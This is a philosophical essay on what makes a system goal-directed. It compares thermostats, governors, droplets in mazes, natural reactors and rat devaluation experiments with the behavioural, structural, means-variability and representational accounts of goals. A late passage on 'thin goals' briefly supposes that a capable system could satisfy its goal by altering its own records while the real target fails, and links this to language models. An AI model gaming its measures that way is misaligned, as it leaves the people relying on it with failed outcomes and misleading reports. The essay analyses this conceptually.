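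The conclusion is right, but one step towards it is wrong. Bedau says that in a pendulum the disturbing and restoring forces are equal and opposite at every moment. If they were, a bob at rest to one side would never start to move back. The force of a flick also doesn't depend on the force of the slope. At the bottom of the bowl, the slope's sideways force is zero however hard the flick, so if "deflecting variable" means the flick, the ball satisfies S4. The ball fails S4 only if the deflecting variable is its distance from the bottom, which determines the restoring force. But the matching variable for the kidneys is the water content of the blood, and they would fail S4 too, because that determines how fast healthy kidneys remove water.

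### The shattered bowl

Nagel answered Woodfield by requiring that the deflecting variables be independent of the restoring ones, apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. Bedau calls this condition S5. In a Watt governor, for example, the linkage makes engine speed and arm spread vary together, and without it they could vary independently. The balance must come from the system's structure, not merely from the background laws of nature.

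Bedau replies that if the bowl were shattered, the marble would no longer return to its old resting place after a push, so its return also depends on structure. Gravity alone does not explain the return, because it also acts on a marble among the fragments. Bedau is right if S5 requires only that the balance disappear when the structure does, since the marble in the bowl meets that requirement.

But shattering a bowl is not much like unhitching a governor. When the mechanic unhitches the governor, the engine still has a speed and the arms still have a spread, so one can measure both and find that they vary independently. Shattering the bowl removes the slope and the force it exerted, so there is no longer a restoring force that could vary independently of distance.

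This suggests a stricter version of S5. The system must contain two parts whose states can each still vary when someone removes the connection between them, and the connection must make one state follow the other in a way that restores the end state. The governor meets this condition, but the marble does not, because the only other part of its system is the bowl, which does not change as the marble moves. Lifting the marble out therefore leaves no second state that had been following the first. This reason does not depend on breakage, so Bedau's case defeats the version of S5 that he states but not the stricter one.

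Other equilibrium systems do defeat it. Take two identical water tanks joined near the bottom by a pipe, with the water at 30 centimetres in both. Pour enough into the left tank to raise it to 40, and water flows through the pipe until both stand at 35. If h₁ and h₂ are the levels and the flow is proportional to their difference, then

dh₁/dt = −a(h₁ − h₂) and dh₂/dt = a(h₁ − h₂),

so the difference shrinks as e^(−2at), where a is a positive constant. With a closed valve in the pipe, any level in one tank can go with any level in the other. With the valve open, each level responds to the other, and the tanks return to equality after every disturbance. They satisfy the stricter S5 with respect to equal levels, and they are as good an example of parts that respond to one another as one could ask for. Still, nobody thinks that two tanks and a pipe aim at equality.

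S6, which Bedau takes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, requires that the connection between the deflecting and restoring variables not be "simple and direct". This seems to exclude the marble and to admit a guided missile or a woodpecker searching for grubs. In reply, Bedau imagines an absurd machine in which a steel bob hangs from a rubber band and a balloon, above an electromagnet, and the whole hangs from the bob of another pendulum. It sits in a chamber without gravity, a waterfall far outside powers the magnet, and the temperature inside depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The machine is very complicated but, he says, no more goal-directed than a plain pendulum.

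The machine may not work as described, since a balloon does not float without gravity, but a hook in the ceiling would fix that. The more serious problem is that most of the complications lie outside the path from a displaced bob to the force that brings it back. The waterfall and the traffic on the bridge alter the conditions in which the bob swings, but they do not respond to its movement, and the path remains short. S6 was about that path, so the machine does not refute S6.

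In a row of a hundred connected tanks, water poured into the first raises the level in the second, then the third, and so on to the last. The last tank can affect the first only through the ninety-eight between them. The connection is long and indirect, but the water is still just settling to a common level. This example shows that Bedau's conclusion about S6 is sound, although his own machine does not establish it.

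### A sensor and a separate supply of energy

Bedau infers from the failure of S1 to S6 that no amount of added complexity can turn an equilibrium system into a goal-directed one, and he concludes that a goal-directed system's behaviour must also be good for something. But every system he uses as a counterexample is passive, and so are the tanks. None contains a part that detects a deviation and draws on a supply of energy to correct it. He mentions negative-feedback accounts only in a note, where he says analogous conclusions hold for them without working through one.

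A condition for goal-directedness might require that some part of the system changes state with the deviation from the end state, and that this change controls a supply of energy that corrects the deviation. This condition combines the two halves of the 1943 paper, active behaviour and control by the margin of error. It needs both, because the energy requirement alone would admit a ball that someone nudges off a ledge inside the bowl, since the nudge supplies almost none of the energy of the fall, and the error requirement alone would admit the force −kx.

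The condition excludes every counterexample to S1 to S6. In the joined tanks, the water poured in supplies the energy for its own redistribution. Bedau's electromagnet has a separate energy supply, but its current is the same wherever the bob is. A light sensor beside the bob could change that by switching the magnet on only when the bob is off centre. Bedau's remark that adding a magnet does not create a goal is much less convincing about this modified pendulum, which differs little from a governor. This is encouraging for the structural view, because our judgement about the pendulum changes with a specific change in its structure, not merely with added complexity.

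The Watt governor meets the condition, since its arms act as the sensor and steam supplies the energy. The regulation of water in a mammal's blood also meets it. Certain brain cells respond to the concentration of the blood and release a hormone that changes how much water the kidneys keep, while food supplies the energy. The heating thermostat meets the condition too, so anyone who adopts it must accept that the thermostat has a goal. Tugby, who counts both thermostats and snake plants as arguably goal-directed, would not consider this a serious drawback.

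Some early writers on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, would have objected to the energy requirement. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* describes the common problem of organisms and machines as one of signals in closed paths, for which "considerations of energy were immaterial". On this view, information travelled round the circuit. But a ball's position also carries information about how far it is from the bottom. The energy requirement gives "signal" a definite sense, because a signal can control far more energy than it carries, while a push can deliver only the energy it has.

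The energy supply need not be inside the system. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the bird controls energy that remains in the air. But a bird that soars towards its nest and corrects its course with small wing movements is as clearly goal-directed as a falcon that flaps. It meets the condition as long as "separate" means only that the sensor controls the supply. The growth of a tadpole into a frog, which Nagel counted as goal-directed, is a harder case. Cells in a tadpole respond to many chemical signals, but no obvious part of the tadpole registers how far it still is from being a frog. A defender of the condition must either find sensors spread through the whole process or give up one of Nagel's clear cases.

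Natural nuclear reactors raise a more serious difficulty. About two billion years ago, in what is now Gabon, groundwater seeped into rich deposits of uranium ore and started a nuclear chain reaction. Water slows the neutrons that uranium gives off, which makes them more likely to split further atoms. As the ore heated up, it drove the water off and the reaction died down. When the ore cooled, the water returned and the reaction started again. Some of these reactors ran for hundreds of thousands of years. The amount of water in the ore changed with the temperature and controlled the release of energy from the uranium. If extra water flowed in, the reaction produced more heat, which drove the surplus away. The ore seems to meet every part of the condition, yet hardly anyone would say that it had the goal of keeping its temperature within bounds.

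A defender could accept that the ore, like the thermostat, is goal-directed, since the two work in much the same way. The alternative is to deny that the water was a sensor, on the ground that registering the temperature was not its purpose. But this reply relies on purposes, and the system-property view was supposed to explain goals without them.

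## The view that a goal-directed system must find a way round obstacles

The uranium ore in Gabon corrected its temperature mainly by driving out water, whereas an animal that is too hot can sweat, pant, move into the shade or lie in a stream. One amendment to the behavioural test builds on this difference by requiring means-variability instead of plasticity. Under this amendment, a system has a goal only if it can find a way round whatever blocks its usual action.

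### Romeo and the iron filings

James (1918), in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, contrasted iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. When nothing is in the way, both move straight to their targets. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it and never pass round its edge. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way. James made the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog under an upturned jar of water. The bubbles rise and stay there, although a short move downwards would take them past the rim. The frog explores, swims down and comes out, which James described as "again the fixed end, the varying means".

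James offered the ability to find a way round obstacles as the mark of a mind. Russell used nearly the same criterion to distinguish living things from lifeless ones. He granted that a rolling stone comes to a natural stop and that a physical system may reach the same equilibrium from different starting points, but he did not accept that either uses alternative means.

One can state the condition as follows. A system is directed at an end only if, when its usual action fails to bring about the end, it does something else, and

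1. the new action is different in kind from the usual one, and
2. the system does it because it leads to the same end.

The second clause excludes luck. On a modest reading, it requires only that failure trigger the new action and that success stop it, so the system doesn't need foresight. *Stentor* passes on this reading because it switches from one response to another while the irritating particles keep coming. A stricter reading requires the system to choose whichever action would work. Romeo passes on both readings because he climbs a low wall but looks for a gate in a high one.

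A ball caught in a dent fails this test. If the bowl from the earlier example has a dent in its side, 5 centimetres from the lowest point, a ball at rest in the dent lies about 6 millimetres higher than the bottom of the bowl. If the lip of the dent is 1 millimetre above the ball's resting height, the ball would have to rise 1 millimetre before it could drop 7. It stays where it is because no sideways force acts on it there, and nothing about the ball changes however long it stays. James's bubbles are stuck in the same way, except that they would have to sink before they could rise further.

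Some of Russell's animals pass this test easily. Rats that have lost the pituitary gland cannot keep up their body temperature in the normal way, and they build much larger nests. A dung beetle that has lost its hind legs rolls its ball with its middle legs and the stumps. If it loses its middle legs too, it uses the stumps and the end of its abdomen. Without its front legs, however, it is helpless.

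Like Bedau's requirement of two independent restoring forces, the condition excludes the Watt governor and the heating thermostat. It also excludes Russell's sparrows, which never varied their method. Some people would welcome the thermostat's exclusion, but it is hard to believe that the sparrows were not trying to build a nest. Using different means may therefore be good evidence of a goal without being necessary for having one.

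### Shaken balls and running water

If someone shakes the bowl, the ball can get out of its dent. Suppose that the shaking is random, like the jostling of molecules in a warm liquid, and that its typical energy would lift the ball by a height D. In the long run, the odds of finding the ball at the bottom of the bowl and not in the dent are roughly

e^(H/D) to 1,

where H is the difference in height between the two resting places. With H at 6 millimetres and D at half a millimetre, the odds are about 160,000 to 1. The greater width of the bowl would raise them further.

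The ball gets past an obstacle and reaches its usual end state, but it meets neither clause. The jolts that free it are like all the others. They do not begin when the ball gets stuck, and they continue after it reaches the bottom, where it stays only because the bottom is deep. Random movement alone does not disqualify a system. If the shaking grew stronger whenever the ball stopped short of the bottom and died down once it got there, the bowl and shaker together would meet the second clause on its modest reading.

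Water in a stream also gets past a rock. Where a current of 1 metre per second meets the rock head on, the water piles up by as much as 5 centimetres, and the extra pressure pushes the oncoming water to either side. When a dam blocks the stream, the water behind it rises only because more arrives from upstream. If the supply stops when the surface is a centimetre below the top of the dam, the water stays there. If the supply continues, the water spills over the lowest point, which can look more like trying another method than flowing round a rock does. But the water would also rise in a deep pit with no way out, so the fact that rising leads downstream does not explain why it rises.

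### Droplets in a maze

Lagzi, Soh and colleagues (2010), in *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets*, described a harder case, an oil droplet that finds its way through a maze. According to *Physical maze solvers* (2016), a review of such devices, the maze was about 16 millimetres square, with channels 1.4 millimetres wide in silicone rubber. The experimenters filled it with an alkaline solution and put a block of gel soaked in hydrochloric acid at the exit. Within about 40 seconds, acid spreading from the block created a pH gradient along the channels, with the lowest pH at the exit. They then placed a droplet of oil or solvent, mixed with a fatty acid, at the entrance. The droplet took the shortest path through the maze to the acid.

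Differences in surface tension move the droplet. Fatty acid that has lost a hydrogen ion lowers the surface tension of the liquid, and most of it has lost one in an alkaline solution. Nearer the exit, more of the fatty acid still has its hydrogen ion, so the surface tension is higher. Liquid at the surface flows from low tension to high and carries the droplet with it.

A viewer who watched only the droplet might say that it avoided the dead ends and chose the shorter of two routes. Suzuno, Ueyama and colleagues (2014), in *Maze Solving Using Fatty Acid Chemistry*, give a simple model of why neither description is needed. Let c be the concentration of fatty acid that has lost its hydrogen ion, high at the entrance and close to zero at the exit. In a steady state, c satisfies Laplace's equation, ∇²c = 0, and nothing diffuses through the walls. For a narrow channel, with s as the distance along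 it, this becomes

d²c/ds² = 0,

so c changes at a constant rate between one junction and the next. In a dead end that rate is zero, because nothing can flow through the closed end, and the droplet has no slope to follow into it. If two channels join the same two junctions, c falls by the same amount along both, so the slope is steeper in the shorter one. With lengths of 20 and 30 millimetres, it is one and a half times as steep.

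A solution of Laplace's equation also has no low points inside the maze, only at the exit, where the acid holds c down. In effect, the acid and the walls produce a bowl without dents. The droplet's usual action, moving down the slope, never fails, so the droplet never has to do anything else. It passes through the maze without meeting an obstacle in the sense the condition requires.

Suzuno and colleagues also sent a dye powder through mazes of this kind. The powder marked the shortest path in about 10 seconds in simple mazes and within 60 seconds in a maze based on the streets of central Budapest. Later it also marked longer routes, and a little drifted into dead ends. Nobody would say the powder was looking for the exit. The comparison with Lagzi's droplet is not exact. The droplet releases fatty acid, which helps to create the current that carries it, whereas Suzuno and colleagues put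 fatty acid in all the liquid, so the current did not depend on the powder. Even so, the acid and the walls determine the direction of the motion that the droplet contributes.

The usual reply to the maze-solving droplet is that the surrounding gradient, not the droplet, contains the route. *Physical maze solvers* makes this reply more exact by comparing such devices with an algorithm Lee published in 1961. The algorithm labels the squares next to the exit 1, their neighbours 2, and so on through the maze. It then starts at the entrance and always steps to the neighbour with the lowest label. In the droplet experiment, the spreading acid does the labelling before anyone puts the droplet in. *Electric field assisted motion of a mercury droplet* describes a faster version, in which a voltage between the entrance and the exit does the labelling and the droplet travels at about 20 centimetres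 per second.

### Animals that follow a scent

A moth that flies up a plume of scent and a cell that crawls towards a chemical also depend on something in their surroundings. If that dependence meant that the droplet was not goal-directed, the moth and the cell would not be goal-directed either, yet most people who use the reply want to count the moth. Daniel McShea's theory treats the dependence as normal, because it holds that an outside field directs every goal-directed thing.

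Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that organisms respond to markers of what matters to them, not to the thing itself. Blood platelets, for example, cannot detect an injury directly. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein they come into contact with when an injury occurs. Animals can also learn new markers by association. If relying on markers disqualified a system from being goal-directed, nearly every living thing would be excluded.

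Whether a system makes its own gradient does not mark the difference either, because a cell that has made a gradient follows it much as a droplet does. Living cells often make their own gradients, as Tweedy, Knecht and colleagues (2016) found in *Self-Generated Chemoattractant Gradients* for cells that break down an attractant spread all around them. *Physical maze solvers* describes an experiment in which a cell did this in a maze that began with the same concentration of a growth factor everywhere. The cell used up the growth factor near it, fresh supplies came in only through the exit, and the cell climbed the resulting gradient to get out.

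A more useful test is what a system does when the gradient points the wrong way. *"Self-Assisted" Amoeboid Navigation in Complex Environments* (Hecht, Levine and colleagues, 2011) tested this in a computer simulation of a crawling cell. The maze walls stopped the cell but let the chemical signal through, so in some places the gradient pointed into a corner or a dead end. The cell could slide round anything up to its own size, because it kept pushing out new protrusions wherever it was free to move, but larger walls trapped it. Hecht and colleagues made its steering more erratic where the gradient was weak, which gave it some chance of wandering free, but it still got stuck in 70.1 per cent of about 250 runs. In two other mazes it got stuck every time, pressed against a wall like James's filings. Lagzi's droplet would presumably do the same if the walls of its maze let the acid through.

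Hecht and colleagues then had the cell release a repellent as it went. The cell now steered by

attractant − repellent,

and the longer it stayed in a corner, the more repellent built up there, until it turned round and left. Its success rate rose from 29.9 per cent to as high as 99 per cent. The repellent worked as a memory of where the cell had been, although it lay outside the cell.

Real animals have methods other than following a gradient. A moth that loses a scent plume stops flying upwind and flies from side to side until it finds the scent again. A dog whose trail runs under a fence looks for a gap. The reply about gradients therefore disqualifies an animal as goal-directed only if it would stop where the scent stopped, as some very simple animals may.

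### What counts as a different means

The first clause requires the new action to be different in kind, but it is not obvious how to tell whether it is. When the cell with the repellent leaves a corner, it moves away from the attractant, which looks like a new kind of action, but it is still following the rule of climbing the difference between the two chemicals. The droplet in the maze raises the same question, because its straight-line distance from the exit sometimes grows before shrinking again, even though it always moves to a lower concentration c.

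Romeo's behaviour also fits a single rule, such as "do whatever gets to Juliet soonest". Every system that reaches its end has some quantity that falls all the way there, at the very least the time left until it arrives. So fitting a single rule doesn't show that a system has only one means. At the other extreme, if each direction in which a ball rolls counted as a separate means, the ball would have infinitely many.

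A better standard is based on how the system produces its actions, so that two actions differ in kind if the system could lose the ability to perform one and keep the other. By this standard, producing body heat differs from building a nest, and a beetle's use of its middle legs differs from its use of its hind legs, since the middle legs can work without the hind legs. Rolling left and rolling right are not different kinds of action for a ball, because the same slope and weight produce both.

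The standard is weak without its second clause. *Surface Rolling Active Magnetic Emulsions* (Khan, Gardi and colleagues, 2025) describes oil droplets that can move in two different ways. In a solution with plenty of surfactant, a substance that lowers surface tension, the droplets swim along the surfactant gradient. Each droplet also contains a cluster of magnetic particles, so a rotating magnetic field can make it roll along a surface, even against the gradient. Rolling frees a droplet that is stuck in a gradient trap. But the experimenters turn on the field to get the droplet out, so they, not the droplet, switch means for the sake of an end.

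Even a system that does its own switching may have only reflexes. James reports that a headless frog will wipe acid off its right knee with its right foot, and that if this foot has been amputated, the frog will often use its left. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes argued that mere machinery could not do this, since pulling a gun's right trigger does not fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. James did not endorse the argument, and later compared the regularity of such movements to that of a jumping-jack.

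A simple heating system refutes the argument. Suppose a house has a boiler with its thermostat set to 20 degrees and a separate electric heater that comes on at 17. If the boiler breaks down, the room cools to 17 and the heater starts, then turns off when the room is warm. The two devices can fail separately. On the modest reading of the second clause, the house has found another means to the same end, yet it has only two fixed responses to cold. The frog's spinal cord could work in the same way if irritation that lasts long enough sets off the other leg. Adding more responses would make the behaviour more versatile but would not change its nature, so the range of a trained network's responses does not by itself show that the network plans.

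The stricter reading excludes the house, because the heater would come on at 17 degrees even if someone had turned it round to warm the garden. Romeo, by contrast, would stop climbing a wall once he learned that Juliet had left by the gate. James said that a lover's path "may be modified indefinitely", and no fixed list of responses could match that. But nothing at the foot of the wall guides Romeo to the gate as the pH guides a droplet to the exit. He must already know something about the gate, or about how to look for one, so the stricter reading already relies on information inside the system about its goal and how to reach it.

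## The view that the goal must be represented inside the system

Several philosophers have held that a system has a goal only if one of its inner states represents the end and helps to produce the behaviour directed at it. Romeo, for example, looks for a gate because he already has some idea of where Juliet is. As Okasha explains, Andrew Woodfield held in *Teleology* (1976) that our core concept of a goal involves wanting to achieve something, and that a broader concept covers any process whose inner cause is sufficiently like wanting. Frederick Adams (1979) and Roger Faber (1986) started from negative feedback and also required inner representation.

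This view excludes the marble, since nothing in the marble or the bowl specifies the bottom separately from the slope that pushes the marble there. It also excludes the uranium ore in Gabon, which stayed within a temperature range even though no part of it specified a temperature. But the main argument for the view is based on goals that a system never reaches.

### Missed, missing and impossible goals

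Tugby points out that a homing missile drawn away by a decoy still had the goal of destroying its target. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouching is consistent with waiting for a mouse, but also, as Tugby notes, with waiting for a bird. Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals". If having a goal is just showing a pattern of behaviour, and the pattern fits several goals equally well, then there is no fact about which goal the cat has, so the problem is not just that an observer can't tell.

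The usual reply is that the cat was waiting for a mouse because it would have pounced if one had come out. But it would probably have pounced on a small bird too, so this does not settle what it was waiting for. Tugby discusses a harder case, in which a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door. The dog seems to be trying to get out because it would leave if the door opened. But suppose there is a deep freeze outside. When the door opens, the dog feels the cold on its nose and decides to stay, although it had been trying to get out. One could add that the dog would leave provided its goal did not change, but then the definition of a goal would be circular. The representational view avoids this circularity by identifying the goal with an inner state that the dog is in while it paws.

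A machine that always overshoots raises the same difficulty. If Rosenblueth and colleagues' light-seeking machine swings further past its target each time, the limits of its motors may eventually keep it swinging regularly from side to side. It would then reach that regular swing from many starting points and return to it after a push, so swinging would be its goal under the behavioural test.

A heating thermostat can have an impossible goal. Take the room from the earlier example, with 5 degrees outside and a boiler that adds 3 degrees an hour, and turn the dial to 40. The boiler never switches off, so

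dT/dt = −0.1(T − 5) + 3 = −0.1(T − 35),

and the room settles at 35 from every starting temperature. An observer who knew only this would take 35 for the goal. Adams would say 40, because he held that the position of a thermostat's dial represents its target. When it is 15 degrees outside, the same boiler could warm the room to 45, and the thermostat would hold it at 40. A patient observer could therefore discover the right answer from behaviour. But the dial was already at 40 on the cold day, and its position explains what the system would do on the warm one.

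An alchemist looking for the philosopher's stone, a substance supposed to turn lead into gold, cannot reach it or receive a signal from it, because it does not exist. Tugby makes this point about scientists who search for an element they have no hope of discovering, and adds that such cases are especially awkward for any theory that requires feedback from the target. The representational view can explain the alchemist's search, because he can have an idea of a stone that does not exist. The idea combines things he knows separately, such as lead, gold and turning one thing into another. It guides his search because he can try each new powder on molten lead and throw away the ones that fail.

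### Tadpoles and torpedoes

Nagel's tadpole is a problem for Woodfield's broader concept, which depends on a resemblance to wanting. If the resemblance must be close, tadpoles, kidneys and torpedoes have no goals. If it can be loose, they have goals only by analogy with us, but Nagel wanted an account on which they literally have goals.

Okasha answers that a representation need not be conscious or resemble a belief. Cognitive scientists routinely attribute representations to parts of an organism, such as its visual system, without supposing that the organism is aware of them. A system could produce goal-directed behaviour by representing the goal, comparing it with the system's actual state, and changing that state to match. Okasha thinks inner representation is the most promising candidate for what all goal-directed processes share, but he admits that some may lack it. The tadpole's genome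 would have to represent a frog, which is a more controversial claim than that a brain represents the world.

A salamander that loses a leg grows another and stops when the leg is complete. This might not require anything in the salamander to represent a whole leg, even though it may seem to. Each cell might respond only to its neighbours and stop dividing when no gap remains between them. If development turns out to work like that, a defender of the representational view would do better to accept that a tadpole's development isn't goal-directed than to stretch the notion of representation. That concession is tolerable because, as Okasha says, understanding how a tadpole becomes a frog tells us nothing about how a salmon finds its stream, so the two may never have belonged in the same category.

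It is harder to deny that the Watt governor is goal-directed, since it is one of Nagel's best examples. It has no dial, and the speed it maintains depends on the weight and length of its arms and on the linkage to the valve. If the linkage represents a speed, it is hard to deny that the curve of a bowl represents the bottom.

### Does a thermostat's dial represent a temperature?

The numbers on the dial are for the householder, and the heating would work just as well without them. The dial affects the heating only by positioning the contact. Suppose a repairer fits a new strip that bends less for each degree, so that with the dial at 20 the room stays at 23. If the dial represents 20 because of the number, its meaning depends on the people who read it. If it represents 23 because that is the temperature it leads to, a thermostat can never be badly calibrated. The room might still not reach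 23, for example if the boiler broke down, but the thermostat could never aim at 20 and hold the room at 23 by mistake.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske dealt with problems of this kind in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He began with indicators, which are states that occur only when some condition holds. The bend of the strip, for example, indicates the strip's temperature. An indicator cannot be wrong in itself, since a strip beside a hot lamp still bends according to its own temperature. It misrepresents the room's temperature only if its function is to indicate that temperature, and the people who made and installed the thermostat gave the strip that function.

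Dretske also asked how a state could cause anything because of what it means. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the words she sings have a meaning, but nonsense at the same pitch and volume would have shattered it too. Similarly, the strip switches on the boiler by touching a contact, whatever its bend indicates. Dretske's solution was to distinguish two kinds of cause. The triggering cause is the event that sets off the behaviour now, such as a drop in the room's temperature. The structuring cause explains why that event sets off this behaviour rather than another. For the thermostat, the structuring cause is the electrician's wiring of the strip to the boiler rather than the doorbell.

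The electrician chose the strip because its bend indicates temperature, so what it indicates helps to explain why the boiler comes on, but only through the electrician's knowledge. When an animal learns, no one wires the connection for it. If pressing a lever brings a rat food only when a light is on, a brain state that indicates the light may come to cause the rat to press. The state acquires this role because it indicates when pressing brings food. Dretske concluded that in such cases the meaning of an inner state explains what the animal itself does. By his standard, neither the strip nor the dial represents anything for the thermostat. The drawback is that a state's meaning then depends on its past, which Nagel had left out of his system-property view.

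### Four tests for a represented goal

Clever-looking behaviour is poor evidence that an animal represents its goal. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they seem to survey the ground before setting out. Okasha describes experiments which found that they use a simple rule about the horizontal lines in view. An inner state should pass four tests to count as representing a goal, and it is not obvious that the spider's rule passes them.

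1. The state can be wrong, or in the case of a goal, unfulfilled. What it specifies can differ from what is so or what comes about.
2. It can change while the rest of the system stays the same, and the behaviour changes to suit.
3. It works when the goal is absent, including when the goal has never existed.
4. It combines with information about means, so that the same goal leads to different actions when the system has different information about what its actions will do.

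Information about means is required because a goal alone does not determine any action. A man who wants to cool down opens the window if he thinks it is cold outside and shuts it if he thinks it is hot. Bennett (1991) observes in *How to read minds in behavior* that belief and desire help to explain behaviour only in combination, and that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks.

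The thermostat's dial resembles a representation of a goal in some ways. Its setting goes unfulfilled when the boiler breaks down, one can turn it without changing anything else, and it can be set to 40 in a room that has never been that warm. But the setting does not combine with any information about means, because no part of the thermostat contains information about what closing the switch will do. If an installer connects the switch to a motorised window by mistake, then on a winter's day the cold strip closes the switch and the window opens. The room gets colder, so the window stays open.

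The American philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined improving a thermostat step by step in his essay "True Believers" (1981). He noted that nothing in a simple thermostat ties its states to temperature, since the same controller could regulate something else if it were wired differently. He then gave it more ways of finding out how cold the room is and more ways of warming it. With each addition, fewer arrangements of the world would fit its inner states, until it became natural to say that they were about the room's temperature. Dennett thought there was no definite point at which real belief began, which is consistent with his view that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system depends on how well they predict its behaviour.

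More sensors make it easier to tell when the thermostat is wrong. If a lamp heats one of five sensors, the thermostat can treat that reading as an error because it differs from the other four. More ways to act are not enough by themselves, as the example of the house with a boiler and an electric heater showed. But if the thermostat could learn that its boiler had failed, and then draw the curtains or order a repair depending on which would warm the room, it would pass all four tests. Anyone who denied that it represented a goal would need a reason other than its being a thermostat.

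### What rats do when their food loses its value

Psychologists have a way to find out whether an animal is acting for an outcome. A rat that presses a lever for food may be using two pieces of information, that pressing brings food and that the food is good. Alternatively, past rewards may have tied pressing to the sight of the lever, in which case the rat has a habit. In a simple model of the first possibility, the rat's tendency to press is

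P × V,

where P is the probability that a press brings food and V is the food's present value to the rat. In a simple model of the habit, each reward changes the strength h of the link between lever and pressing to

h + a(1 − h),

where a is a small positive number. V does not appear in the second model, so if the food loses its value after training, h stays as it was until the rat presses again and something follows.

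In a devaluation experiment, experimenters lower V without letting the rat press the lever. One method is to let the rat eat the food and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. They later return the lever but deliver no food, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now brings something unpleasant. If it presses less than rats whose food has kept its value, it must be using what it knows about the food.

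Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, describes an experiment of this type by Anthony Dickinson, D. J. Nicholas and Christopher Adams in 1983. After some initial training, rats earned 30 rewards in each of two sessions. For one group, rewards depended on the number of presses, so faster pressing brought more food. For another, a press earned food only after a certain time had passed, so faster pressing made little difference. When the food had lost its value, the first group pressed significantly less than rats whose food was still good. The second group showed no such drop. The experimenters got the same results with further groups that they matched for either the chance that a press would earn food or the time between rewards, so neither factor explains the difference. After equally short training, then, one rat could press a lever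 for the sake of the food while another pressed the same kind of lever out of habit.

Long training can also produce habits. In 1982, Adams rewarded every press, and let some rats earn 100 rewards and others 500. After devaluation, the rats with 100 rewards pressed less than their controls, while those with 500 pressed about as much as theirs. When the food came back, all the rats with devalued food pressed less, so the long-trained ones had learned to dislike it too. The long-trained rats' steady pressing in the test also counts against the idea that illness had merely put the rats off the chamber, since that should have affected both groups. In another of Adams's experiments, rats that had worked for only 100 rewards but had received hundreds more without pressing were also insensitive to the food's loss of value, so repetition was not the only cause of the habit.

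It is less certain how reliably practice turns an action into a habit. Nelson reports that Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that rats were still sensitive to devaluation after long training, in experiments that used several actions and several rewards. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found the same when rewards depended on the number of presses, and even when every press earned a reward, as in Adams's experiment. These results cast doubt on a theory about how habits form, but they give no reason to reject the devaluation test, which they rely on.

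Another experiment by Dickinson and colleagues, in 1998, changed P. Rats learned to press two levers for food pellets. One group earned 120 pellets on each lever, and the other earned 360. The experimenters then delivered a sugar solution at random times, on average every 30 seconds, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. The rats with less training pressed that lever less. Those with more training kept pressing both, even though they got less sugar as a result.

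Dickinson counts an animal's action as goal-directed only if it shows both kinds of sensitivity. Okasha thinks it is too strict to require that the animal be able to learn how a reward depends on its actions. He has a point, since an animal with a fixed belief about where food comes from could still act on that belief because it wanted food. But it would need the belief, because if nothing in the animal connected food with any action, wanting food could not explain why it pressed a lever instead of turning in circles.

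The rats' information about the food can also be out of date. Making them less hungry has no detectable effect in such tests unless they have already eaten the pellets when they were not hungry. A stored value therefore guides their pressing, and this inner state can clearly be wrong, because it can differ from the value the food would now have if they ate it.

Dretske's account does not distinguish the pressing of the briefly trained rats from that of the long-trained rats. The long-trained rats also acquired their habit because pressing had brought food in that chamber, so he could give their pressing the same kind of structuring cause. His account explains how an inner state came to control behaviour, but a rat may go on pressing after it has stopped caring about the food. A version of the devaluation test would not separate a briefly trained rat from a thermostat either, because turning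 the dial down to 15 immediately stops the system from heating the room to 20. Unlike the thermostat, the briefly trained rats are sensitive to a change in what their actions bring about. An experimenter could test a trained network by changing the value of an outcome and by changing what the network's actions bring about, and could also look inside it for a state that specifies a goal.

### Rich models and thin goals

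*Desire homuncularism*, which develops suggestions by Dennett (2017) and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, argues that a system's goals can be as thin as a traditional thermostat's, however complex its model of the world. For example, Dennett's thermostat might have an excellent model of the weather, the house and the price of fuel, but still aim only at making one number in its memory equal 20. The paper's main example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and it suggests that the same may be true of modern language models. It borrows the philosopher Keith Frankish's description of such systems as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", where "conative" means relating to wanting.

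A goal is thin if many states of the world would satisfy it, including some that merely fool the system. A company that aims only at profit might be satisfied by false figures in a spreadsheet. A volunteer club is harder to fool, because its aims are a compromise among its members' different motives, and someone would have to deceive each member separately. The club's goals also shift when members join or leave, whereas a company can replace an employee and still pursue profit. *Desire homuncularism* concludes that a complex desire must consist of simpler desires in the system's parts.

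Its point about thin goals usefully corrects Dennett's thermostat example. A system with five sensors is harder to fool with a lamp, so a better model does tie the goal more closely to the room. But if the system's goal is to bring its estimate of the temperature to 20, and it discovers how to alter the estimate directly, it can meet that goal while the room freezes. A cleverer system is more likely to find such a shortcut. The four tests do not rule this out, because a system can pass them by representing a goal and using information to pursue it, even if the goal concerns only the system's own records.

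The step from thin goals to parts with desires of their own is less convincing. Suppose a house has ten rooms, each with its own thermostat, and a single boiler that runs at a compromise among their settings. Replacing one thermostat with another set differently changes the temperature the whole system aims at, and fooling the system completely would take a lamp at each of the ten thermostats. The house has distributed goals that are hard to fool, but nobody would say that it cares how warm it is. A defender can answer that thermostats don't care about anything, while the parts of a real agent do. But then having many parts with different goals doesn't explain caring, and something else must explain why the simplest of those parts care. Deacon proposes that these simplest parts are processes that keep one another going, so that caring begins with a system's work to maintain itself and not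 with a representation of a goal.

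## The view that the system must have been selected for its end state

The natural reactors in Gabon and a thermostat both keep a temperature within bounds, but people make thermostats because thermostats do this. On the historical view of goals, that difference determines which of them is goal-directed. A system is directed at an end if it exists because it, or earlier systems of its kind, brought about that end before.

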